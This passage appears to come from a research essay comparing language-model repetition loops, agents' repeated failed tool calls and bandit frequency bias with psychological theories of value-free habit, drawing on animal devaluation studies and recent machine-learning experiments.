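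To reduce the repetition, He and colleagues collected outputs the model had produced before this training and looked for passages that appeared at least three times. They kept everything up to the third occurrence as context and applied the unlikelihood loss to at most 256 tokens of that occurrence. They did not penalize the first two occurrences, which leaves room for necessary repeats. A separate loss trains the model to match the frozen copy's probability of stopping at each point.

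The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over three sets of competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 22.99% | 7.55% |
| With the unlikelihood loss | 23.66% | 2.92% |
| With the stopping loss | 26.34% | 6.46% |
| With both | 27.82% | 4.77% |

The unlikelihood loss prevented most of the overlong answers but barely improved accuracy, so stopping a loop does not by itself lead the model to the solution. Most of the gain came from the stopping loss, which also taught the model to continue when it would have given up. With both losses, the models with 4 and 8 billion weights were also more accurate than with the original method, by 3.7 and 1.3 points.

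These figures describe the models' answers and do not show whether each repeat still makes the next one more likely. Self-reinforcement persisted after the older form of unlikelihood training, so it may have persisted after this one too.

Lazaridis and colleagues also found that removing loops does not always lead a model to finish its answers. They tested the training method that Liquid AI published in July, which teaches a model to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop begins. Before this training, Qwen3.5-4B looped on 181 of 400 prompts. Afterward it looped on none, but its answers to 113 of those 181 prompts still ran to the length limit. A version trained for longer looped on 26 prompts and lost considerable accuracy on six of seven benchmarks.

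### Changing activity inside the network

Another method is to edit the parts of a network that support a loop. Lazaridis and colleagues did this in four Gemma 4 models by permanently changing the weights of selected neurons or, in one model, switching off three larger components. On prompts and random seeds that they had not used to choose the edits, the number of loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. Four of the six prompts were rewordings of earlier ones, so it is unclear how well the result generalizes.

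In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the effect of a single neuron removed all 13 loops on the original prompts. On the new prompts, it only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 outputs. A two-neuron edit left one loop, but the model then gave 70 per cent of the requested list items, down from 80.

When outputs could run longer, the edits mostly changed how the two largest models failed. The models stopped repeating exact phrases but corrected themselves endlessly. One wrote thousands of tokens about the title of a television episode, including "I am looping", without ever settling on an answer; editing neurons cannot supply a fact that the model hasn't learned.

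*Qwen-Scope* (Deng et al.) suppresses features during training to stop models from switching languages mid-answer, adding a loss whenever the features for the unwanted language become too active. It does not use this method against loops, because the repetition features also support normal copying.

Deng and colleagues amplified the repetition features to produce bad examples for a kind of reinforcement learning that compares a group of answers to each question. Endless loops are otherwise so rare in these groups that the model gets little practice in avoiding them. The researchers amplified the features for one answer in each group, which made that answer likely to loop and score badly. The features remained available for normal copying.

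This training made loops very rare on about 10,000 separate prompts in all three models, which had 1.7 to 30 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced loops only modestly. The method goes further than a decoding penalty because the trained models need no intervention while they write, but the frequency of loops doesn't show whether self-reinforcement itself has weakened.

Effects on other abilities were mixed. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose by 2 to 6 points, while scores for following precise instructions fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered the instruction scores of the two smaller models. None of the benchmarks measures copying on request by itself, which Deng and colleagues had wanted to protect.

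## What psychologists mean by a value-free habit

In a repetition loop, each copy makes the next one more likely, whether or not the copying achieves anything. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether habits in animals and people can grow in a similar way, through repetition alone, or whether they need reward.

### Thorndike's two laws

Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, proposed two laws of learning. Under the law of effect, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction followed it, and less likely if discomfort did. Under the law of exercise, a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation the more often the animal has made it there. The two laws can conflict, and Thorndike thought that an indifferent response made often might prevail over a more satisfying one made rarely.

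Under both laws, learning strengthens a bond between a situation and a response. Hearst (1999) stresses in *After the Puzzle Boxes* that satisfaction strengthens this bond but does not become part of it. On this view, a rat that has learned to press a lever doesn't expect food when it presses. Food that followed earlier presses has just made it more inclined to press.

Thorndike later lost confidence in the law of exercise. In his best-known experiment on it, blindfolded people tried to draw four-inch lines hundreds of times, without learning how long their lines were. If repetition strengthened responses, the lengths they drew most often at first should have become even more common, but they did not. People did improve when he told them the length of each line. According to Hearst, Thorndike concluded that repetition might play some role but mattered mainly because it allowed reward to have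 an effect.

### Four explanations of a lever press

Suppose a hungry rat has pressed a lever hundreds of times for food pellets, and now presses it again. One explanation is that the press is goal-directed, meaning that the rat presses because it knows this brings pellets and it wants them. In that case, it should stop if it loses either the knowledge or the desire.

A second explanation is a cached value, a stored estimate of how much reward pressing brings. After each press, the estimate V moves towards the reward r that the rat has just received:

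V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the difference r − V is the reward prediction error. Researchers call this learning model-free because it doesn't use a model of what leads to what. They call planning with such a model "model-based". *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains that relying on one stored number saves computation but makes the animal slow to adapt when circumstances suddenly change. The number also doesn't record what the reward was, so it stays the same when the rat has had enough pellets.

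The press could also be a value-free habit, meaning the rat presses because it has often pressed in this cage before. Food may have prompted the early presses, but the pressing would have strengthened the habit.

Finally, the rat may have joined several movements into a fixed sequence in which it walks to the lever, presses it and turns to the food tray. Once the rat starts the sequence, it carries out the rest without a new decision at each step. This explanation concerns how the rat organises its movements, so it is compatible with the other three. A desire for pellets, a cached value or mere repetition could each set off the sequence.

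### Outcome devaluation

To find out whether an action is goal-directed, researchers can make its outcome unwanted and see whether the animal still performs it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical version with two actions:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution.
2. The researchers let it eat as many pellets as it likes, until it no longer wants them.
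3. They give it access to the lever and the chain, and count how often it uses each.

A goal-directed rat should press the lever less and keep pulling the chain. A rat with a strong lever habit should go on pressing.

Neither action produces food during the test, so the rat can only use what it learned beforehand. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now brings something it doesn't want. Its cached value for pressing would then fall, and it would press less even if it had never known which food the lever produced. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had an hour to eat one of two foods and then a ten-minute test without rewards. Afterwards, the researchers offered both foods to check that the devaluation had worked.

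The amount of training often affects how animals respond to devaluation. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) discusses an experiment in which some animals had earned 120 rewards before devaluation and others 360. Devaluation reduced early pressing in the animals with shorter training, but those with longer training resisted it. Likewise, in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had trained only briefly pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been working for than after filling up on another.

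### Contingency degradation

Researchers can also leave the food as desirable as before and break its link with the action. After the rat has learned to press for pellets, they start to deliver pellets whether or not it presses. The strength of the link is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If a press brings food 60 per cent of the time and food never comes without a press, ΔP is 0.6. If food also arrives 60 per cent of the time without a press, ΔP is zero, and pressing doesn't make food any more likely. A goal-directed rat should notice this and press less.

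Unlike the devaluation test, this procedure gives the animal new experience of rewards, so cached values can adjust too, though slowly. The explanations differ more clearly if an animal repeats an action many times without any reward:

| Explanation | Food devalued, none given in the test | Food arrives without pressing | Many presses, never any food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed action | pressing drops at once | pressing drops once the rat learns that it is pointless | no reason to press |
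| Cached value | pressing continues at first | pressing drops slowly | no tendency to press |
| Value-free habit | pressing continues | pressing continues until something else draws the rat away | tendency to press grows |
| Fixed sequence | the rat may finish any sequence it starts | the rat may finish any sequence it starts | depends on what strengthens the sequence |

The devaluation test separates goal-directed actions from habits, but it can't show whether a habit stores a value. A rat that keeps pressing the lever after the food is devalued might have a high cached value for pressing or no cached value at all.

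### A model of habit without value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig gave the value-free explanation a mathematical form in *Habits without Values* (2019). After each action, the habit strength H of every available action a moves towards what the animal has just done:

H(a) ← H(a) + α(c(a) − H(a))

Here c(a) is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for the others. The formula has no reward term, so a press that earned nothing strengthens the habit as much as one that earned a pellet.

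If habit strength starts at zero and α is 0.1, the first press raises it to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the third to 0.27. After n presses in a row it is

H = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

which gives 0.65 after ten presses and 0.88 after twenty. The second ten add much less than the first because each press closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

On its own, such a habit cannot find out which actions are useful. The model therefore has a goal-directed part, which estimates the value Q of each action from its expected outcome, and a controller that decides how much weight each part receives. In simplified form, the drive towards an action is

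D(a) = w × H(a) + (1 − w) × Q(a)

where w is the weight on habit. The animal tends to choose the action with the highest drive.

Suppose devaluation has reduced the value of pressing to zero, and the rat could instead groom itself, which has a value of 0.5 and no habit strength. After ten presses, pressing outweighs grooming if w is above 0.43, and after twenty, w only has to be above 0.36. Longer training therefore makes it easier for habit to prevail, even if the controller doesn't change w.

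Miller and colleagues' simulations reproduced both the failure to respond to devaluation and the slow adjustment to contingency degradation. They also produced perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices more than their rewards justify. Many models of choice include perseveration as a separate term, but in this model it results from the same rule that produces habits.

The simulations also covered reward schedules. On a ratio schedule, each press has the same chance of earning food, so a rat that presses twice as often earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a delay and the next press collects it, so extra presses earn little. If the controller gives goals less weight when actions make little difference to rewards, habits should take over sooner on interval schedules.

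Results on a ratio schedule fit this idea. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol on such a schedule. Even after at least 100 sessions, they pressed the alcohol lever less if they had just had alcohol. Extensive practice therefore doesn't always make an animal insensitive to devaluation.

### A teaching signal in mice

The term c(a) − H(a) in the model measures how much the animal's action differed from what its habits predicted. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for such a signal in the brains of mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right for a reward, depending on whether high or low tones were more common. During the task, the researchers measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, in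 the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain.

Dopamine there rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as they learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the sounds. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the response. In another part of the striatum, dopamine followed reward prediction errors.

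The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as the mice made their choices. This had no immediate effect on the choice, but over the session the mice became more likely to choose the side that the stimulation had reinforced. The mice therefore seem to use the signal to learn a connection between a sound and an action.

In a simulation, a learner with only the value-free part chose left and right at random, because it could only repeat its own random choices. A learner with both parts learned faster than one with only the value-based part. Real mice seemed to rely on the tail of the striatum only later in learning. Inhibiting its neurons had no significant effect early in training, but the effects grew consistently once performance passed 65 per cent.

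Miller and colleagues use a separate controller to balance habits and goals. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, value-based preferences instead fade as rewards become predictable, leaving the value-free ones to determine behavior. The experiments are strong evidence for a value-free teaching signal, but the claim that this signal explains resistance to devaluation still comes from models.

### Separating frequency from value in people

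People usually repeat the actions that bring the most reward, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or reward has shaped their choices. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) designed two tasks to separate these influences and trained 220 people over five days. The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data.

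In one task, people chose between two shapes to earn points. Suppose a pentagon and a circle were each worth five points. The pentagon appeared 30 times a day next to a three-point shape and 10 times next to a seven-point shape, while the circle appeared 10 times next to a three-point shape and 30 times next to a seven-point shape. Anyone trying to earn points would choose the pentagon about 30 times a day and the circle about 10. The screen always showed the points for both shapes on offer, so people could learn the value of a shape they rarely chose.

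After training, the two equal shapes appeared together, and the screen no longer showed points. People tended to choose the shape they had chosen more often before, and they chose it faster, but they did not like it any more than the other. Past frequency had a much weaker effect on choice than reward did. On the same scale, its coefficient was 0.22, compared with 2.26 for the difference in points.

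Another possible explanation is that people valued the pentagon because it was usually the better of the two shapes on the screen. People also preferred shapes with more points, so Nebe and colleagues could rule out relative value as the only influence, but it might still have had some effect.

The other task avoids this problem because it had no rewards. A frame appeared around one of two abstract figures, and people had half a second to choose that figure. In one pair, the frame marked the same figure 80 per cent of the time over 600 trials. When people could later choose freely, they slightly favoured the figures they had chosen more often. This result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.039), and past frequency did not affect how quickly people chose the figures or how much they liked them. The researchers acknowledge that following the instructions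 may also have felt rewarding.

The two tasks give the law of exercise some support, though the effect of repetition is small. Mathematical models fitted to the choices between shapes gave mixed results. In the planned comparison, a model that learned only from reward did best overall, with very strong evidence in its favour for 140 of 213 people. A later comparison, which was not part of the registered plan, added a model in which giving more weight to repetition meant giving less to reward. This model clearly fitted best for 211 people.

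### Why habits are hard to produce in the laboratory

Overtraining has been a standard way to produce habits in animals, but it works poorly in people. According to Nebe and colleagues, only one laboratory study had shown that extra training made people less sensitive to devaluation, and two larger studies failed to replicate the result. Training may be too short, and the sudden change in an outcome may be so obvious that people start to think about what they are doing.

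The same 220 people also did established habit tasks. In one, they pressed a button for snacks, ate one snack until they were full, and then kept pressing for it about as much as before. In another, they collected diamonds worth different numbers of points. When the best diamond became worthless, they switched to another, but more slowly than they had made their usual choice. In a contingency degradation task, they pressed less when they also received money without pressing, so that task showed no sign of habit.

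Scores on six tasks, including one for model-free learning, were almost unrelated to one another, and none was meaningfully related to what people reported about their everyday habits. If these tasks all measured a general tendency to form habits, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. The weak relationship between scores is a problem for every theory of habit, because a result from one task may not apply to another. However, the researchers did not measure how consistently each task scores the same person, and unreliable scores could hide a real connection.

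### Repeated mistakes

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) used seven datasets with 594 participants to examine what people learn from their errors. In most of the experiments, people had to find out which of three keys went with each picture. They learned between two and six pictures at a time and saw on the screen whether each answer was right.

With only a few pictures, people avoided wrong keys they had already tried. With six pictures, they largely lost this ability, and in two datasets people late in learning were more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make a new one. Cached values cannot easily explain this, because each error should lower the value of the wrong key.

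The best-fitting model combined working memory, which is fast but limited, with a slow habit process that strengthened whichever key the person pressed. When Collins simulated a simple choice task, the habit process alone performed at chance. When working memory steered most choices towards rewards, good actions became the most frequent, and the habit process learned to favour them. Its preferences then looked much like those of a learner that tracks value, so researchers can easily mistake one for the other in an experiment.

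### The case for cached values

Defenders of cached values can point out that reward has a much larger effect than repetition in Nebe and colleagues' data. A cached value also directs behaviour towards useful actions by itself, whereas a value-free habit needs another system to choose those actions first. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, for example, the value-based part did the early learning.

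Extinction, the decline of an action that no longer brings a reward, is also easier to explain with cached values. If the value of pressing is 0.88 and α is 0.1, ten unrewarded presses reduce it to 0.31. The same ten presses would raise the strength of a value-free habit from 0.88 to 0.96. Bogacz notes that real animals eventually press less. Miller and colleagues' model can account for this only if the goal-directed part leads the animal to do something else, after which the habit weakens.

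Value learning can also be automatic. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* discusses experiments in which people credit a reward to features such as the location of their response, even when they know that location doesn't predict reward. So behaviour can be rigid and unhelpful without being value-free.

Cached-value models also predict when habits take over. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* predicts that an animal choosing between two almost equally good rewards will remain goal-directed even after long training. If one reward is clearly better, planning adds little, and the model predicts that habit will take control. Researchers can therefore test the model by varying the rewards as well as the amount of training.

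Some evidence supports the division between goals and habits without favouring either theory of habit. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) links model-based learning to weaker habits, which we would expect whether or not a habit stores a value. Both theories may also be right. Collins found that adding a value-learning process to the memory and habit model did not improve its fit, but accepts that such a process might contribute more in other tasks.

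### Habits and goals

An animal acting out of habit repeats the same action even if its result changes, while an animal pursuing a goal can change its action to get the result it wants. Suppose the lever jams while the rat is still hungry. If the rat has the goal of getting pellets, it should look for another way to get them, such as pulling the chain if it knows the chain now delivers them. If it has only a lever habit, it has no reason to try the chain.

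The rat may switch to the chain without having a goal. If pulling the chain has often produced food, it may have a high cached value, and the rat may turn to it when the value of pressing the lever falls. A new solution is better evidence of a goal. For example, a rat might explore a passage when it is full and see pellets at the end. If it later goes straight there when the lever jams, past reward can't explain the choice. Repetition can't either, because the rat has pressed the lever far more often than it has used the passage.

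Persistence is therefore weak evidence of a goal. A rat that gives up on a broken lever after a minute and finds another way to get food is pursuing food more effectively than one that keeps pressing for an hour, though the second rat may look more determined to get it. The two rats may behave identically while the lever works, since many habits begin as actions that served a goal.

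## Whether a repetition loop counts as a habit

The argument that a repetition loop is a value-free habit, one that acting strengthens whatever the outcome, has five premises:

1. Repetition alone makes further repetition more likely.
2. No reward reaches the model while it generates text.
3. A recurring cue triggers each step.
4. The behaviour continues when it achieves nothing.
5. The system stores the tendency.

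The premises about repetition and reward are well supported, and the premise about storage is the weakest. The definition also requires that the earlier actions be one's own, a condition missing from the list.

### Repetition without reward

The best evidence for the premise about repetition comes from Xu and colleagues' random strings, which became more probable even though only earlier copies made them likely. The effect is much weaker in people, as Nebe and colleagues' choice task showed. However, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, which fitted mathematical models to human responses, reports evidence that people learn habits through repetition only, and that the number of repetitions determines a habit's strength. Repetition alone therefore has a clearer effect on language models than on people.

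But self-reinforcement does not drive every loop. In Pipis and colleagues' hard-junction puzzle, the probability of jumping back did not rise as the loop went on. Such a loop isn't a value-free habit, however long it runs, because repeating the action doesn't make it more likely.

The premise about reward is literally true, since the software computes no reward during ordinary generation. Token probabilities are also different from values, although greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability much as an animal might pick the action with the highest cached value. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues define value as expected future reward in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, whereas pretraining fits a probability to how often a token comes next. For example, a model trained only on the moves of losing chess players would give losing moves high probabilities.

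The objection is stronger for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, because their probabilities partly reflect rewards from training. Those rewards might explain why such a model often writes "Wait", but they cannot explain why a sentence becomes more probable between its third copy and its tenth. A cached value changes only when a reward arrives, and none arrives between those copies. Training may also have rewarded copying in general. That would explain why the model tends to copy, as natural selection may explain why animals form habits, but it would not make each new repetition depend on a reward.

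Another objection is that the model is only making a correct Bayesian inference that the text is repetitive. The loop could still be a habit, since habit learning can itself be Bayesian, and Nebe and colleagues cite a Bayesian model of habit learning based on repetition. The inference is also correct only for text from elsewhere, not for the model's own greedy output.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, raise a related problem. A language model is trained on many descriptions of human behavior, so it may produce a human-like response by extrapolating from them, without sharing the process that produces the response in people. They examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had tested and excluded this explanation for a model trained on text. The problem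 applies less to loops, because nobody has described how people continue a string like "fría backed rounds Manganiello". This shows that the model is not reproducing a description of habit, but not that people and models repeat themselves through the same process.

### Cues that the model supplies

Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues report in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that most definitions describe a habit as quick, automatic and triggered by a stimulus or a situation. A loop has such triggers, because each token is both a response to the previous ones and a cue for the next. In the crater example, "The South Crater is located" leads to "on", which then becomes part of the cue for "the". This resembles the rat's fixed sequence of movements, except that the rat also needs a cage and a lever, while the model generates the text that cues it.

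The cue does not have to be an exact match. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' attention as they wrote new responses. As the context grew, attention to the agent's earlier responses kept rising, while attention to user inputs stayed about the same. Tokens also attended unusually strongly to tokens at similar positions in those earlier responses (the tenth token to those around the tenth position, for example), which suggests that position within a response can serve as a cue. This is weaker evidence than an experiment with pasted text, because attention shows where information could come from, not what caused the next action.

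Language models have no obvious counterpart to the speed of human habits. People in Nebe and colleagues' study chose a shape faster if they had chosen it often, but a standard transformer uses the same layers for a token it has repeated fifty times as for a new one. Researchers therefore can't use a model's response time to tell whether a behaviour has become automatic.

### Outcomes that could matter

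The crater loop plainly achieves nothing, but that is weak evidence that it is a habit. Researchers can devalue the outcome of a rat's lever press, but a repeated sentence in an essay has no outcome to devalue. Its insensitivity to value is therefore trivial, and is shared by things that aren't habits, such as a dripping tap.

Even when an action has an outcome, insensitivity to its value doesn't prove that the action is a habit. Watson and colleagues point out that devaluation tests infer habit when devaluing the outcome makes no detectable difference to behaviour. An animal might also show no difference because it is confused, never learned which action produces which food, or is trying out other responses. The study might also include too few animals to detect a difference. *Investigating habits* gives the example of animals that approach a signal for food rather than the food itself.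 This behaviour seems sensitive to its outcome in some conditions but not in others. For reasoning models, the obvious alternative to habit is ignorance, since a model may repeat the last step of a proof because it can't find the next one.

Agents make a better test because their actions succeed or fail. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, tasks in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan compared the probability of making a failed call before and after the context included a record of that call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average.

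To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Having the failed call in the context accounted for 83 per cent of the rise in its log probability. The error message made the call slightly more likely in the office tasks and slightly less likely when three of the models repaired Python programs.

Gumaan also tried an invented message saying that the call had succeeded. In five of the six models, the call was on average a little more likely after a failure than after a success, though in two of these the difference was within the margin of error. An agent that has successfully set a reminder has no reason to set it again either, so this difference is weaker evidence of a failed devaluation test than the rise above the starting level. The call became more likely even though all the agent had learned about it was that it did not work.

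Something similar happens in conversation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate how closely a model's final answer followed its previous response. The distribution of ratings did not differ significantly whether the earlier material was good or bad.

These results could mean that the pull of the earlier action is too strong or that the agent's grasp of consequences is too weak. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to respond to cues, with a short training period for one copy and a long one for the other. They would then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback.

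| | Excess habit | Weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores devaluation | only after long training | after short or long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns what | intact | impaired |
| Effect of silencing the link from cue to response | sensitivity returns | sensitivity does not return |

A value-free habit would give the same results as excess habit. Schulz and Scheuber consider the silencing test the most informative, because an agent could produce the behavioural pattern just by having read about habits. The test requires an agent whose two components researchers can tell apart. To test loops, researchers could vary the number of copies in the context instead of the length of training.

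### Where the tendency is stored

Nebe and colleagues define habits as slowly and incrementally learned associations between stimuli and responses. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* similarly describes them as links in memory between a situation and a response. A loop does not fit these descriptions well. It can form within a few copies, and it does not change the model's weights, so in a new conversation the South Crater sentence is no more probable than it was before the loop.

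Schulz and Scheuber distinguish lasting states, which survive a fresh start without the earlier text, from states that exist only in the context. In the second case, they write, the machine itself has not changed and "the text is doing the work". On this view, a loop is a passing state because it exists only in the context.

The best reply is that memory can be stored in the context as well as in the weights. While an agent works, its context holds everything it has done so far, so the model and its context together store the tendency. A person's habit would also disappear if someone could erase the memory behind it. A state can also be real without lasting. Schulz and Scheuber compare states in the context with amphetamine psychosis, which fades within days after a person stops taking the drug.

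This reply shows that the tendency exists, but the system stores it differently from a habit. The model works out the tendency again at every token from the transcript in its context. Psychologists usually describe a habit as a connection that has grown stronger and no longer depends on a record of each occasion. A looping model is more like someone who wakes up each day with no memory, reads in a diary what they did on previous days, and does it again.

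A loop therefore requires both a general tendency to copy and a tendency to repeat a particular sentence. The general tendency is stored in the model's weights and lasts, but the model did not acquire it by repeating that sentence. Repeating the sentence does create the specific tendency, which lasts only while the copies remain in the context. In a rat, by contrast, pressing a lever would produce a single lasting change specific to that lever.

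The transcript is also easy to edit. Wan and colleagues cut an agent's history back to the latest round whenever it reached twelve rounds. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score on eight kinds of task to 68.9, from 54.4 with the full history. In a maze, the score rose from 39 to 83. Attention to the matching positions in earlier responses fell by 7 per cent. A shorter context may have helped in other ways, but the results are consistent with a tendency that weakens as soon as the text causing it is removed.

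### Whose repetition counts

A habit comes from what one has done. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* uses this to distinguish habits from classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate events without having to act. Miller and colleagues' habit system counts only the animal's own past actions, but it includes those that the goal-directed system chose, so a deliberate action can turn into a habit.

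Self-reinforcement can occur even when the model did not produce the repeated text. Xu and colleagues typed in the copies themselves, and the probability of another copy still rose. In Gumaan's experiment, Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by dropping an argument, and recorded them as the agent's. The models became more likely to make these calls even though they had never made them before.

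In a transformer, the same tokens produce the same activations whoever wrote them, apart from small numerical differences, so authorship can matter only if something in the text reveals it, such as the markers that show whose turn it is. Xu and colleagues expect a model's own greedily decoded sentences to be strongly reinforced because they start with a high probability, so an equally probable sentence written by a person should be reinforced in much the same way.

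It helps to separate the cause of the effect from the feedback. Let p(n) be the probability that the model writes another copy when the context already contains n copies. The cause is the text in the context, which makes p(n) rise with n. The feedback is that each copy the model writes increases n by one. Either can occur without the other:

| | p(n) rises with n | The model adds the copies |
|---|---|---|
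| Copies that an experimenter pastes in | yes | no |
| Loop in a Markov program | no | yes |
| Self-reinforcing loop | yes | yes |

Acting makes the same action more likely only in the last row, so only that case could be called a habit. The pasting experiments are still good evidence about such loops because they measure p(n) without the feedback, but they measure something closer to the effect of exposure. People can come to like things just by encountering them often, which isn't usually called a habit.

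Nebe and colleagues' task without rewards is close to the borderline, because the frame determined people's choices but they still had to respond themselves. Forcing a speech model to say "purple" is similar, except that the experimenters also made the response for it.

### Four hard cases

When a user asks a model for the same line ten times, each copy makes the next more likely, as in any loop, but the repetition is what the user wants. A useful repetition can still be a habit, since Nebe and colleagues count brushing one's teeth after a meal as one. If the model stops after ten lines, the request still controls its behaviour, but if it writes an eleventh, the repetition has continued past its purpose, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants.

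When a model copies a user's table, it takes each row from the user's text. It has not written the row before, so no earlier action of its own can have strengthened its tendency to write it. A definition of habit that counted repetition of any text in the context would wrongly include this case, which is a good reason to require that the model's own earlier output strengthen the tendency.

The layout is different, because the same column separators recur in every row the model writes, and each one helps keep the next row in the right form. This kind of self-reinforcement is useful and has little to do with getting stuck. Yan and colleagues found a similar benefit in multiple-choice prompts. When they hid the questions and the option text in the solved examples, LLaMA-65B still kept its answers to A, B, C or D. It kept to those letters much less reliably when they replaced the recurring option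 letters or the word "Answer:" in the examples.

A reasoning model may keep making the same mistake, as on the divisibility problem from the AIME, because it has learned something wrong. In that case, its earlier attempts don't cause the later ones, so the repetition isn't a habit, even if it looks like one. Pipis and colleagues found such persistent errors on their puzzles.

A researcher could test whether repetition causes a mistake by deleting the earlier attempts and letting the model try again. If the mistake becomes less likely, the attempts had begun to reinforce one another, but if it stays just as likely, repetition did not cause it. Both results can occur at different points in one answer. On the divisibility problem, the accumulated text probably mattered more later, since even the teacher model got stuck when it took over late.

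An agent that resends a failed command seems to be the clearest case, and part of the effect does behave like a habit. In two of Gumaan's models, the call was typically about 28 times as probable after two records of the same failure as after one, and about 56 times as probable after three. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks on its own with greedy decoding, and 31 per cent of its failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Deleting each failed call from the context raised this share to 80 per cent, though it should stop a habit that depends on the record of those calls. With the call deleted, the context was the same as before the failure, so greedy decoding produced the same command again.

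Blocking the failed commands during decoding reduced exact repeats to 8 per cent. The agent solved 42 per cent of the tasks, the same as before, so repetition was not the main cause of its failures. These were small models, and within each family the larger one copied less, so repetition may cause a different share of failures in the much larger models that companies use as agents.

### The sense of "habit" that fits

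A self-reinforcing loop is a habit in the oldest and least demanding sense, Thorndike's law of exercise, under which making a response strengthens the tendency to make it again. It also fits the idea in *Habits without values* (2019) that habits grow by directly strengthening recent actions, if we treat the model and its context as a single system and consider only one run. Watson and colleagues wrote that this theory lacked direct experimental support, but the dopamine recordings in mice and Nebe and colleagues' results now provide some.

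The loop is not a habit in the sense that most psychologists have in mind, which is a lasting association that an individual has built up slowly through its own behaviour. It is not a cached value either, because it grows without any reward. The closest term from research on people may be "repetition bias", which *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* uses for a tendency to repeat earlier actions regardless of their value, and distinguishes from the habits that devaluation studies find. Such a bias might contribute to the development of a habit in people, but in a language model with fixed weights it does not last beyond the context.

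## Tests that set repetition against reward

Because an agent's actions have outcomes, researchers can build a history in which the most common action brought little reward. The agent's next choice then shows whether it is influenced more by how often an action appears in the context or by how much reward the action brought.

### One button pressed a hundred times

The simplest task of this kind is a bandit, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, on bandits. The prompt describes a room with, for example, ten coloured buttons. Each button has a fixed average payoff, and individual payoffs vary randomly around it. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, and its context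 lists its earlier presses and their rewards.

The researchers wrote the history themselves to measure frequency bias, the tendency to choose the most common action in the context even when another has brought more reward. They took between 2 and 10 random button presses, repeated the last one up to 100 times, and computed the probability the model gave to each button as the next press.

Suppose green has given a reward of 0.9 and red 0.2, and the history then repeats red 30 times. Red is the "frequent" choice. Green, the button with the highest reward so far, is the "greedy" choice, and the remaining eight buttons are "other". When one button was both the most frequent and the most rewarding, Schmied and colleagues counted it as greedy. So whenever the model made a frequent choice, it passed over a button with a higher reward in the history.

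Gemma 2 2B chose the frequent button 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the 27B model. The small model chose it 70 per cent of the time with ten repeats or fewer, and increasingly often as the researchers added more. Cached values can't easily explain this, because red's poor record should keep its value below green's.

The 27B model became less certain of its next press as the repeats accumulated, and it mostly chose the button with the highest reward. Yan and colleagues found that self-reinforcement is stronger in larger models, which seems to conflict with this result, but their sentences had no rewards attached. A larger model may copy more readily and still respond to rewards so much more strongly that they outweigh its tendency to copy.

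The 27B model had a different weakness. It explored too little. When it played by itself with ten buttons, it tried only 6.5 of them on average, and it rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses. The 2B model tried four. When the 27B model had to press every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as a standard bandit algorithm. It could use the rewards it had seen, but it seldom looked for more. An agent can therefore stay with a mediocre action because it has never tried a better one, and from the outside this looks the same as a habit.

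### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from pretraining. They therefore trained the 2B model on bandit tasks with reinforcement learning, using the payoffs as rewards. In histories with ten repeats or fewer, the share of frequent choices fell from 70 to 35 per cent.

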